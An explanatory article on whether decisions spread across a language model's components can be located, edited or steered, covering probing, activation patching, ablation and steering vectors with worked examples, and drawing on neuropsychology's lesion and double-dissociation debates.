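# Can decisions spread across a neural network be edited or steered reliably?

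## What it means to locate, edit or steer a decision

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Part of this research aims to control a model by finding the internal state behind a behavior and changing it, instead of rewording the prompt or retraining the model. For example, suppose a language model agent has several software tools and calls the weather tool when a user asks about the weather in Tokyo. A researcher with access to the model's internals might want it to call the search tool instead, on the same prompt. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this switch in a small Gemma model. The new call was well formed and passed the words "weather in Tokyo" to the search tool.

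Locating a decision means finding the parts of the network it depends on. Editing it means changing the network's parameters so that the decision comes out differently from then on. Steering it means changing the network's internal activity while it runs, without changing the parameters. When a decision depends on one place in the network, the natural plan is to locate that place and edit or steer there. Some decisions have no such place, or none that the usual searches find, but steering can sometimes still work.

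### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, often thousands of numbers long. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, build their account of the rest around the residual stream: the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer adds to it twice. The attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and then a feed-forward layer, usually called an MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. With some rescaling left out, a layer turns the vector x into

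x + heads(x) + MLP(x + heads(x))

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. The next token is either the one with the highest score or a random draw that favors high scores.

From here on, "component" means one attention head or one MLP layer. Gemma 3 4B, the model in the Tokyo example, has 272 heads and 34 MLP layers, so a search for where a decision is made starts with 306 candidate components. The search is possible because, as the formula shows, each component adds its output to the stream. The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions, and a researcher can remove or replace one and see how the scores change. Other contributions may also change, because later components take the altered stream as input.

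In the tool example, Wu and colleagues wrote the start of the answer into the prompt, stopping where the tool's name had to come next. The decision then depended on which option scored highest at that position. Many decisions are harder to tie to a single position.

### Five techniques

Probing means training a small classifier, the probe, to predict something from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds on examples it has not seen, the information is decodable, but the model may not use it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets and probed the state at the line break, before the second line began. In the largest models of three families, that state held decodable information about the coming rhyme word. Ma and Rui then replaced the state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B often switched to the new rhyme. Qwen3-32B and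 Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, although the probes had worked on them too.

The overwriting step is called activation patching. It copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the behavior carries over too. Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a constant, such as its average. It is the counterpart of a brain lesion, and any conclusion drawn from it assumes that the remaining parts go on working as before. In both techniques, the researcher compares some output, such as the gap between the model's scores for two tools, with and without the intervention. Ablation tests whether the choice depends on the component, while patching tests whether the component carries what differs between two particular inputs.

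A weight edit is a lasting change to a model's parameters, meant to alter one fact or behavior. In the general form that Zhang and colleagues give, an optimizer searches for the change that best produces the new behavior, with a penalty for disturbing old behavior, and may be limited to a chosen subset of the weights. Localization can guide the choice of subset. If the subset doesn't include the mechanism behind the behavior, the edit may fall short, or the behavior may shift to other parts of the network.

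Steering, in its simplest form, is one addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation vector at some layer and token position, v is the steering vector, and the number α sets the strength of the push. The usual recipe for v is a difference of means. The researcher collects prompts that lead to the wanted behavior and prompts that lead to its alternative, averages the activations within each group, and subtracts:

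v = (mean of h over the wanted group) − (mean of h over the other group)

To switch the model's choice of tool, Wu and colleagues needed only two or three example requests per tool. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, averaged the recordings for each tool, and subtracted one average from the other. In their main experiments, they added 0.7 times the resulting vector to the residual stream of a new request. The subtraction removes what the two groups of prompts share, such as their format, but keeps every difference between them, including unintended ones. Requests for a weather tool are also about weather, so the vector may encode the topic as well as the choice of tool.

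### Three meanings of "distributed"

Researchers who call a decision distributed may mean that it is spread over the units of one vector, over many components, or over the tokens of a reasoning text. Each kind of spread hinders intervention in a different way.

The oldest meaning of "spread across a network" concerns units. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasted local representation, which uses one unit for each thing represented, with distributed representation, in which each thing is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. As a result, the activity of single neurons is often not enough to explain a computation, in both brains and artificial networks (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024).

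A network of two units can illustrate what this means for steering. Suppose its state is (2, 1) when it is about to choose A and (1, 2) when it is about to choose B. Both units are active in both cases, so neither stands for a choice. The value of unit 1 distinguishes A from B only while the overall strength of the pattern stays fixed. If the B state doubles to (2, 4), unit 1 has the same value as it has for A. The difference between the units is a better guide. Taking the dot product of the state with the direction (1, −1) subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, which gives 1 for A, −1 for B and −2 for the doubled B. Suppose the network chooses A whenever this result is positive and B whenever it is negative.

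The difference-of-means method gives v = (1, 2) − (2, 1) = (−1, 1). Adding v to the A state at full strength (α = 1) produces exactly the B state. At α = 0.5 the state is (1.5, 1.5), so the difference is zero and the choices are tied. Any larger α changes the decision to B.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Difference | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | A |
| B | 1 | 2 | −1 | B |
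| A plus (−1, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 | B |
| A plus (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | A |
| A with unit 1 set to zero | 0 | 1 | −1 | B |
| B with unit 1 set to zero | 0 | 2 | −2 | B |
| A with unit 1 set to its average | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| B with unit 1 set to its average | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | B |

Ablation gives misleading results on the same code. Setting unit 1 to zero changes A to B and leaves B unchanged, which seems to prove that A is located in unit 1. But setting unit 1 to its average over the two cases changes neither choice, as if the unit played no part in the decision. The direction (1, −1) describes the network better than either conclusion.

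*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this idea. Concepts in a network typically occupy overlapping sets of neurons, so the paper defines interventions that translate the state into new coordinates, change one coordinate, and translate back. In the example, the new coordinates could be the difference and the sum of the two units. A becomes (1, 3) and B becomes (−1, 3), so the difference alone encodes the decision. Whether a decision counts as distributed therefore depends on the coordinates, and being spread over units does not by itself prevent steering.

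Spreading information across a network's connections makes side effects likely when those connections are edited. Hinton and colleagues described a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its pattern for gorillas is similar, the changed connections also raise its estimate that gorillas like onions. They considered this a virtue because it is how such a network generalizes, but it is a problem for someone who wants to change only one fact.

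Hinton and colleagues also argued that distributed patterns sit inside specialized modules, and called their representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale." A decision can therefore be spread across many units of a vector even when a single component writes that vector.

A decision can also be spread over components, and a search that tests one component at a time can miss it altogether. If ten heads each add 0.3 to A's score lead over B, the total lead is 3. Removing one head leaves 2.7, and the model still chooses A. If a researcher instead patches in outputs from a run that favors B, each patched head contributes −0.3. Patching one head then reduces the lead to 2.4, patching five reduces it to zero, and only the sixth changes the choice. Ma and Rui found a similar pattern in Gemma-3-27B. Patching any single head at the line break had no measurable effect, and patching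 the two or three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word did almost nothing. When they patched five heads, 46% of the completions took the new rhyme, compared with 63% when they replaced the entire residual stream at the best layer. Five heads is still a small set, so this decision counts as localized in the sense of depending on a few identifiable components, even though testing single heads would not have revealed it.

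Redundancy can also hide the effect of removing a whole group of components. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes cases where ablating the main heads behind a capability narrowed the gap between the scores but did not remove the capability. An intervention on such a decision has to reach enough components at once, or act downstream, after their contributions have been summed.

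The remaining meaning applies to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their decisions form over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the text itself affects the decision because the model takes its own earlier words as input at every step. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted an agent at many points and forced it to pick a move. The preferred move typically settled about halfway through the text. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) identifies a similar point in reasoning texts. The text up to that point is enough to reproduce the final answer, and later steps have little or no influence on it. Interventions are hard to time because the model's preference may still change several times after an early one, and a late one has to overcome pages of text that support the other choice.

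### When a change counts as reliable

A change to a decision is reliable if it reaches the intended target, holds on new inputs, leaves other behavior unchanged, and beats a matched random control.

Producing the intended decision is a stricter test of an edit than changing the decision. If an agent in a grid can move in four directions, an edit that scrambles its state may often change the move but seldom produce the one the experimenter wanted. The relevant measure is the target flip rate, the share of cases in which the intervention changes the choice to the intended alternative. It also needs a baseline, since the model would have chosen the target on some inputs without the intervention.

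A steering vector built from a handful of prompts can work on those prompts but few others, so it should be tested on prompts that were not used to build it, preferably with different wording and settings. *SteerCheck* (2026) lists earlier findings that steering vectors are brittle when the prompt changes and that their success varies between models and methods.

The two-unit network shows why damage to other behavior is hard to predict. Adding (−1, 1) to the A state leaves the sum of the units at 3, so anything the network computes from the sum stays the same. But it raises unit 2 from 1 to 2, so anything computed from that unit alone changes. In a real model, nobody has a full list of what each computation depends on, so the only way to find the damage is to measure a range of unrelated behaviors with the intervention switched on. Some of the damage can be serious. Zhang and colleagues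 cite evidence that poorly targeted steering may make a model more susceptible to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safety training.

A matched random control is the same intervention with a random direction of equal length, or with equally many random components. It tests whether any sufficiently large change would have had the same effect. This is a real possibility in two dimensions, where a third of all directions would turn A into B at the length used above. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. With 2,880 dimensions, the width of the model that Okcu and colleagues studied, typically only about a fiftieth of the vector's length points along the direction that matters. Beating a plain random vector is therefore an easy test, and failing it counts against a method. The tool vectors of Wu and colleagues passed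 easily, as random vectors switched at most 3 of 210 pairs of tools. In the reasoning agent of Okcu and colleagues, however, the steering vector and a random one each produced the intended move 3.6% of the time.

The effect of steering doesn't depend on geometry alone, though. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), where the strength of the push varies with the context, random directions did about as well as learned ones on six of eleven tasks. Much of the effect presumably came from the varying strength rather than the direction.

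*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses stricter controls. It compares difference-of-means vectors with random vectors of the same length, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts to the same degree. The difference-of-means vectors had an average effect of 0.124 in the intended direction on held-out inputs, while all three kinds of control stayed near zero. Few results of this kind are clearer, even though each comparison used only 20 sampled directions.

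*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) also compares vectors of equal length, with less reassuring results. In a Llama model, the vector for the target task had a normalized effect of 0.824, and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.085. In a Qwen model, the target vector passed the random control, scoring 0.544 against 0.175 for a random direction, but three structured comparison directions scored higher, between 0.612 and 0.665. The Qwen vector did change the model's answers, but its association with the target task explains little of that effect.

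## Testing whether a decision sits in one place

A researcher can test whether a decision is localized by starting with simple tests and moving to more demanding ones. The usual order is to probe for the decision, patch single components, patch groups of increasing size, and finally replace the whole residual stream at one layer and token position. The effect of that last replacement serves as an upper reference point, because patching only a few of the components that feed into that position would not normally have a larger effect. Each patch also needs a matched random control.

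*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to explain what probes and interventions can show. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, refusal can be decoded at that layer, but an earlier computation may be producing both the activations and the refusal. If an intervention at that layer changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal on the tested prompts. Other mechanisms may matter too, and the intervention may fail on new jailbreaks.

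| Result | What it supports |
| --- | --- |
| The probe succeeds, but replacing the whole state changes nothing | The information is present, but the model probably does not use it at that layer and position |
| One component has nearly the effect of the whole state | The decision is localized, at least on the tested prompts |
| Single components do nothing, but a small group has a large effect | The decision is localized to the group and spread over its members |
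| Only large groups have an effect | The decision is distributed over components, or the researcher grouped the wrong ones |
| Random components do as well | The experiment gives no evidence about location |

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) nearly fits the second row. An experimenter inserted a concept into a model's activations at one of several positions, and the model had to report which one. Patching most heads at the end of the prompt barely changed accuracy. The largest drops came from patching a few heads in one layer.

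The whole-state test is useful only at layers well before the output, or at positions before the one where the model answers. The last layer's state at the final position determines the next token, so copying that state copies the choice, wherever in the network the model made it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a decision if the decision fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the decision in a run that would otherwise go differently. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, match these two properties to the two directions of patching activations between runs. Suppose a model answers "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in" and "Paris" after "The Louvre is in". Copying a component's Louvre activation into the Colosseum run tests whether its original activation was necessary for "Rome". Copying its Colosseum activation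 into the Louvre run tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce "Rome".

Corrupting and restoring components can give opposite results. If a later component needs input from both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behavior, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If input from either one is enough, corrupting only one has no effect, but restoring one brings the behavior back. Using only one of these tests can therefore miss components that the other would find. Even if restoring a late component brings back the answer, that does not show the component is sufficient on its own, because it had already received everything the earlier components computed in the run it came from.

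Suppose the model in the earlier example, where ten heads each contribute 0.3 to a total score of 3.0, takes an action whenever the score is above 1.0. Removing six heads leaves a score of 1.2, so the model still acts. Removing a seventh lowers the score to 0.9 and stops the action. No single head is necessary for the action, and none is sufficient, since one alone supplies only 0.3. Yet a single edit that adds −2.5 to the full score lowers it to 0.5 and stops the action.

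A decision can be easy to steer even when testing each component on its own shows no effect. If the attention heads involved all write along one direction of the residual stream, researchers can add a vector along that direction after the last head, without having to identify any of the heads.

Patching the same heads lowers the score by 0.6 each time, as before, so four patches are enough instead of seven. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves more generally that, for decisions that depend on a sum, neither the effect of patching a component nor the effect of ablating it limits the other. Patching moves the score by the difference between the component's contributions in the two runs, while ablation moves it by the component's contribution in the current run.

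Khemais also constructs a case where patching and ablation disagree completely. In its smallest version, two heads each contribute −0.5, and the model chooses B because the total, −1, is negative. On a matched prompt that leads to A, each head contributes +1. Patching either head from that prompt raises the total to 0.5 and changes the choice to A. Ablating either head leaves −0.5, so the choice remains B. Someone who only patched would conclude that each head controls the decision, and someone who only ablated would conclude that neither matters. The disagreement does not depend on self-repair, in which the remaining components partly compensate for a removed one.

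Real models fall at different points between one decisive head and ten small ones. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) covers models that receive both a picture and text, in cases where the picture conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those examples, ablating a single head was never enough to change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Even where the effect was spread out, removing single heads narrowed the gap between the scores by 0.2 to 1.7, which was measurable but too little to change the answer.

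### Five heads and a rhyme

Ma and Rui's rhyme experiments follow the whole sequence. They trained their probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than a probe one token later. Within Gemma-3, the accuracy gap grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. On ordinary text, probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the signal was specific to rhyming.

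Patching one layer at a time showed where the models used the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the first line's rhyme word changed the new line's rhyme in early layers but stopped working around layer 30. At about that depth, replacing the state at the line break began to work, with the strongest effect at layer 33. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme word remained the effective place to patch at every depth. Even replacing the line-break state at all layers at once produced the new rhyme in only 1% and 2% of their completions, compared with 67% in Gemma-3-27B. None of the other 13 models tested showed a clear effect at the line break. In these models, the line-break state may collect information from the rhyme word that no later computation uses.

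To find the group of five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui ranked heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyme word, then patched the top-ranked heads at the same time.

| What they replaced at the line break | Completions with the new rhyme |
| --- | --- |
| Any single head in layers 27 to 45 | No measurable effect |
| Top one, two or three heads | Near zero |
| Top five heads | 46% |
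| Top five heads, path patching | 57% |
| Top fifteen heads, path patching | 32% |
| Random heads, path patching | 0% |
| Highest-ranked MLP layers | 0% |
| Whole residual stream, best layer | 63% |

Path patching limits the change to one route through the network. Ma and Rui replaced only the state at the rhyme word, recorded the resulting outputs of five chosen heads at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise untouched run. This recovered 90% of the whole-state effect (57% compared with 63%). The estimate is rough because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts. The interval around 63% runs from 48% to 78%, which is too wide to distinguish the two results.

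For most practical purposes, the five heads count as a location, since the model has nearly 2,000 heads, all five are in layers 28 and 30, and using random heads instead has no effect. But the decision is not localized in the stronger sense that one part contains it. Ma and Rui did not try every group of five, and another group might work as well. They also measured how often the new rhyme appeared, which tests whether the five heads are sufficient to produce it, but not whether the model could still rhyme without them.

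The jump from near zero with three heads to 46% with five may partly come from the measure. A completion either has the new rhyme or does not, so changing three heads could shift the scores considerably without affecting the count. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that measures with a threshold can make real contributors look unimportant, or make whichever one crosses the threshold look solely responsible. The null results for single heads would be more convincing if a continuous measure were reported with them.

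Steering worked better than any of the patches. Ma and Rui built difference-of-means vectors from 100 prompts for each of ten rhyme sounds and added them at 1.5 times their length. At the line break in Gemma-3-27B, in layers 30 to 40, this produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of completions on new prompts. Averaging over many prompts removes some of what is particular to each, and the extra strength pushes the model further than a natural state would. The whole-state patching result therefore shows how much one recorded state carries, but it doesn't set an upper limit on control.

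### How many heads a decision needs

With more data, a researcher can measure how the effect grows with the size of the group. Saha Roy did this in *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) for Qwen3-14B, a model with 1,600 attention heads, as it assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The prompt contained a list of 5,651 codes. The model writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, so choosing the first letter, which indicates a broad clinical area, is a decision about one token. Saha Roy measured the margin, which is the score of the letter the model wrote minus a combined score for the other letters.

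To test necessity, Saha Roy replaced the outputs of a set of heads with their averages and measured the share of the margin that disappeared. A share above 1 means the choice flips. To test sufficiency, Saha Roy inserted the same heads' outputs into a run on another patient's summary, at a point where the model had chosen a different letter. A recovery of 1 means the set restored as much of the original choice as all 1,600 heads together. "Top" heads support the choice most strongly, and "bottom" heads oppose it most strongly.

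| Heads in the set | Margin lost: top | Margin lost: random | Margin lost: bottom | Choice recovered: top | Choice recovered: random | Choice recovered: bottom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.67 | 0.00 | −0.28 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.76 | 0.02 | −0.48 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
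| 100 | 1.60 | 0.09 | 1.57 | 0.96 | 0.09 | −0.33 |

Eight heads, half a percent of the total, account for about two thirds of the decision on each test. As with the rhymes, the share jumps, here between three heads and eight. The heads were also much the same from patient to patient. When Saha Roy split the patients into random halves and ranked the heads separately on each, the two lists typically shared at least 35 of their top 40.

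The bottom heads show why necessity alone is poor evidence. Removing the 100 heads that most oppose the choice destroys the margin almost as thoroughly as removing the 100 that most support it. A random control doesn't reveal this problem, because removing 100 random heads does little harm. The sufficiency test does, because copying the bottom heads into another patient's run pushes the model further from the original letter. Saha Roy attributes the damage to heads in the larger bottom sets that have strong general effects on the output and that the model needs whichever letter it chooses.

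General effects also distort the ranking. Saha Roy ran the same procedure at random points in the reasoning text, where the model was not choosing a code, and treated a random letter as the choice. The procedure still flagged 309 heads as supporting that letter and 282 as opposing it. The final ranking therefore subtracts each head's effect at such points from its effect at real decisions. When Saha Roy tested one half of the random points this way, using the other half as the baseline, no heads passed.

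Keeping only the top heads and ablating all the others is a weak test of sufficiency, because ablating some 1,500 heads removes so much of the ordinary input to later layers that we learn little about the heads that remain. When Saha Roy tried it, the choice flipped at every set size, including 100 heads. Copying the outputs of a set of heads into another run, with no heads ablated, avoids this loss of input.

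Even for the same model doing the same task, the number of heads that make the decision depends on the standard used. Eight heads carry most of it, and removing forty is enough to flip it. Ninety-two account for 80% of the summed importance. At ten decisions where Saha Roy patched every head separately, between 71 and 397 heads had effects above the noise. A claim that a decision is localized should therefore give the size of the set and the share of the effect it recovers, so that readers can apply a stricter or looser standard.

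The answer also changes with the size of the model. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) measures how a model's answer to one question influences its next answer. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, the ten highest-ranked heads accounted for the whole effect when patched. In models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten accounted for only 0.28 to 0.40 of it, while ten random heads accounted for at most 0.10 in any model. Some decline is unsurprising because ten heads are a smaller share of a larger model, but it still means that tracing a decision to a few heads in a small model is weak evidence that the same can be done in a large one.

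### The choice of unit and metric

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, give an example where almost every choice of method changes the conclusion. They had Gemma-2-9B-it play a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. With no other incentives, it picked 3 in all 50 trials. When the prompt said that picking 3 would cause pain, the model nearly always picked 2. When the prompt attached a numerical amount of pleasure to 2, it picked 2 in about 98% of trials. The main measure was the model's score for answering 2 minus its score for answering 3, which averaged 1.25 before any intervention.

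Bianco and Shiller's probe separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, from the first layers onward. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the prompts contain the words "pain" and "pleasure", and the probe was tested on the same prompts used to fit it. A classifier given only word counts scored 0.741, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The effect of steering depended on the layer and the component. Bianco and Shiller steered the model along the difference-of-means direction from pain to pleasure, with strengths of up to 200 either way. The largest changes in the margin were +0.94 and −1.56 in the residual stream after layer 15, and +2.00 and −2.19 in the attention output of layer 14. In the residual stream after layer 13, the effect reversed, so steering toward pleasure lowered the score for 2 relative to 3. They studied only the first 16 of the model's 42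 layers, so steering may have a larger effect in a later layer.

The direction of the push mattered even more. At the same site and strength, pushing along the direction that separates the output scores for 2 and 3 changed the margin by about +50 and −59. That direction affects the margin by construction, so this test was a check on the method, but it shows how little of the push along the pleasure direction reached the decision. Small pushes along the pleasure direction had almost no effect, and replacing the entire state at that site with the average pain or pleasure state had none. Later layers may still have been getting information about the relevant words from earlier positions. If so, the large pushes show that the site can influence the choice, but not that the choice normally depends on it.

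Bianco and Shiller conclude that the effect in layer 14 is spread over several heads, which may be right, but their evidence is weak. Swapping the outputs of all 16 heads between pleasure and pain averages made a difference of 0.188. Swapping head 2 or head 3 alone made a difference of 0.063, and swapping head 0 or head 1 made none. They report separate results for only these four heads, so one of the other twelve could be responsible for most of the effect. Every margin in the head-level results is a multiple of 0.0625, so the effect of head 2 or head 3 is a single step on the scale. They give no confidence intervals and don't compare these heads with random ones. Swapping the layer's combined attention output made a difference of 0.063, a third of the figure for swapping all 16 heads, even though that output consists entirely of what those heads produce.

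The choice of metric can determine whether steering a head appears to push the model toward an answer or away from it. In Bianco and Shiller's test of head 2, steering strength had a correlation of 0.88 with the probability of 2 when they considered only the tokens 2 and 3, but −0.23 when they considered all possible tokens.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to measure the difference between two answers' scores, because components add to scores but not to probabilities. Raising a score by 2 can increase a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. However, a patch that only damages the model makes the scores of all answers more alike, which lowers the favored answer's score and can look like progress toward the other answer. Checking each score separately reveals this problem.

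The pair of prompts also determines which components patching can reveal. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but not those that make the answer a country, since they do the same thing in both runs.

The result also depends on when the test is run. In 36% of the first-letter decisions that Saha Roy studied, the model could already give the right letter if interrupted during its reasoning, typically seven tokens before it wrote the code. None of the eight most important heads at that earlier point were among the eight most important when the model wrote the letter. Ablating the 16 most important early heads damaged the forced early answer, but the letter the model eventually wrote lost only about a quarter as much of its margin. The heads found at the earlier point do cause the early answer,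 but they are a poor place to change the final one.

Khemais proves that, on a given input, deleting a direction from one attention head's output matrix has the same effect as deleting it from the head's output. But the edited matrix applies at every position of every later prompt, whereas an activation test usually covers one position in a chosen set of prompts. A head that seems dispensable at a line break may be essential elsewhere. Removing a head also changes the input to the MLP in its own layer, so the combined effect of several deletions may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Across 39 ablations in small transformers trained on an artificial task, that sum predicted the edited network's behavior less accurately when this interaction was stronger.

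## What damage to one part can show

Neuropsychologists were using damage to infer what parts of the brain do long before anyone removed an attention head from a language model. They mostly studied people who had survived strokes, wounds or surgery, so they could seldom choose the lesion, but they reasoned in much the same way. If damage to part of the brain costs a person one ability and leaves another intact, that part is presumably involved in the lost ability. Neuropsychologists have long debated when this reasoning fails, and their arguments apply to language models with few changes.

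### One deficit, and two opposite ones

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Lashley reported in 1930 that injury to one visual area of the cortex, and to no other area, abolished a rat's habit of telling brightnesses apart. But destroying any area of that size, visual or not, abolished a learned route through a maze. Losing more than 15% of the cortex, from any part, seriously disturbed the habit of a complex maze, while the habit of a simpler maze survived losses of up to 50%.

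Suppose a researcher destroys 30% of a rat's cortex, and the rat then fails a complex maze but still runs a simple one. This is a single dissociation, in which one ability is impaired and another is spared. Losing any other 30% would have had the same effect, so the result does not show that the missing tissue specialized in complex mazes. The simple maze just needs less cortex. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives an everyday example: a person with a damaged knee may walk normally but be unable to run, although walking also uses the knee.

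In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber considered what could be concluded from damage to the temporal lobes, which impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Showing that the same patients could still tell things apart by touch would not prove that the temporal lobes were specifically visual, because sight might be more vulnerable to damage than touch. Teuber also wanted a lesion elsewhere that impaired touch and spared sight. He called the combined pattern a double dissociation, in which one patient is normal on task I and impaired on task II, and another patient, with damage in a different place, shows the reverse. Difficulty alone can't explain both patients, because each task would have to be harder than the other.

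The best-known pair of patients, HM and KF, had opposite memory impairments. Surgeons had removed parts of both of HM's temporal lobes. He could still repeat six digits forward and five backward, but he could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which everything enters long-term memory through short-term memory, since HM might have lost only the later stage. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet he committed new material to long-term memory normally. When Elizabeth Warrington described the case to Tim Shallice, who later studied KF with her, he told her it was theoretically impossible. KF's results shifted opinion toward theories with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store for spoken digits and words.

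### What the inference takes for granted

Davies lists three assumptions behind such arguments. Modularity means the mind consists of somewhat independent components. Subtractivity means damage can impair or delete components but cannot add new ones, and the undamaged components keep working as before, so far as the damaged ones allow. Universality means all healthy people have the same components, so HM and KF can be treated as damaged versions of the same system.

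Researchers who study language models don't need to assume universality if they make both ablations in the same model, which neurologists cannot do with a patient. They do need it to apply a result to another model, and there it can fail badly. For example, the rhyme state at the line break that controlled Gemma-3-27B had almost no influence in Qwen3-32B. Subtractivity holds in a literal sense because ablating one head leaves all other weights unchanged, although the remaining heads may respond differently to their altered input. Modularity is a more awkward assumption because researchers also use double dissociations as evidence for it.

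The definition of a double dissociation also needs care. Shallice showed that one system with two tasks can produce what looks like one. Suppose that performance on task II falls in step with the damage, while task I holds up well under moderate damage and then collapses. The numbers here are invented:

| Damage to the single system | Task I correct | Task II correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 95% | 60% |
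| 80% | 5% | 20% |

The patient with 40% damage does much better on task I than on task II, while the patient with 80% damage does better on task II than on task I. But the less damaged patient does better than the other on both tasks, as we would expect if the other had simply lost more of the same resource. Shallice's stricter test therefore compares the patients on each task, and requires patient A to do significantly better than patient B on task I and significantly worse on task II. Different amounts of damage to a single resource can't produce this pattern if more damage never improves performance.

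Even a crossover has several possible explanations. The two tasks may share most of their machinery and differ in one small part each. They may use the same two modules, with task I more sensitive to damage in one and task II to damage in the other. Or there may be no modules at all. Shallice gives the example of two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the center of gaze but not at 15, and the other has the opposite pattern. This is a double dissociation, yet the cells that handle the two positions belong to one continuous map.

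### The locality assumption

Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, challenged the idea that undamaged parts of the brain keep working as they did before the damage. She called this the locality assumption and traced it to the view that mental components are informationally encapsulated, meaning that each works without using information held by the others. She argued that processing is instead graded, distributed and interactive, so damage to one part changes how other parts work. Her evidence came from three disorders: a selective loss of knowledge about living things, difficulty disengaging visual attention, and a loss of overt face recognition. In each case, she argued, dropping the locality assumption gave a more plausible account of the healthy mind.

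Some patients with brain damage can no longer say much about animals or plants but do far better with tools and furniture. Under the locality assumption, the natural conclusion is that the brain has a separate store for knowledge of living things. Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, built a network without such a store. They divided its knowledge into visual features (what a thing looks like) and functional features (what it does or what people use it for). Living and nonliving things had features of both types, but visual features made up a larger share for living things. Damage to the visual units mainly impaired knowledge of living things, and damage to the functional units mainly impaired knowledge of nonliving things. The network therefore showed a double dissociation between the two categories, although neither had a component of its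 own.

Damage to the visual units also impaired the network's functional knowledge of living things, even though the functional units were intact. This happened because the features of each thing support one another, and for living things most of that support comes from visual features.

A small invented example shows the mechanism. A network represents a duck with eight visual and two functional features, and a hammer with four visual and six functional features. Each feature stays active only if at least half of the object's other nine features are active. A lesion then removes three quarters of the visual features. The duck keeps two features of each type, so each has only three active partners and turns off. The hammer keeps one visual and six functional features, so each has six active partners and stays on. A researcher who tested this network's knowledge of what ducks do would find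 it gone and might report damage to a functional store for animals, even though the lesion removed only visual features.

Farah's critics did not all object to the same thing. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, did not dispute her conclusion but found her terms too loose to evaluate it. Bischof (1997), in *Locality, modularity, and computational neural networks*, complained that the debate had used locality and modularity interchangeably, and defended a "weak" form of modularity. Plaut (1994) put his position in the title of his reply, *Parallel distributed processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*. (Parallel distributed processing is the school of network modeling to which Farah's examples belong.)

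In the duck example, every surviving unit follows the same rule as before the lesion, but the units' outputs change because their inputs have changed. Network models therefore satisfy locality if it requires only that the surviving units' rules stay the same. To infer a part's function from a deficit, though, a researcher also needs the other parts' outputs to stay the same, and Farah's example counts against that assumption.

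Another commentary published with her article accepted her case against locality but not her case for distributed representations. It noted that many neuropsychologists had already dropped the locality assumption without becoming radical network theorists. This reply seems right, because interaction alone can spread the effects of damage. Even if every unit stands for one thing, a unit that depends on its neighbors can fail when they do. The distant effects of an ablation are therefore not evidence that a network's representations are distributed.

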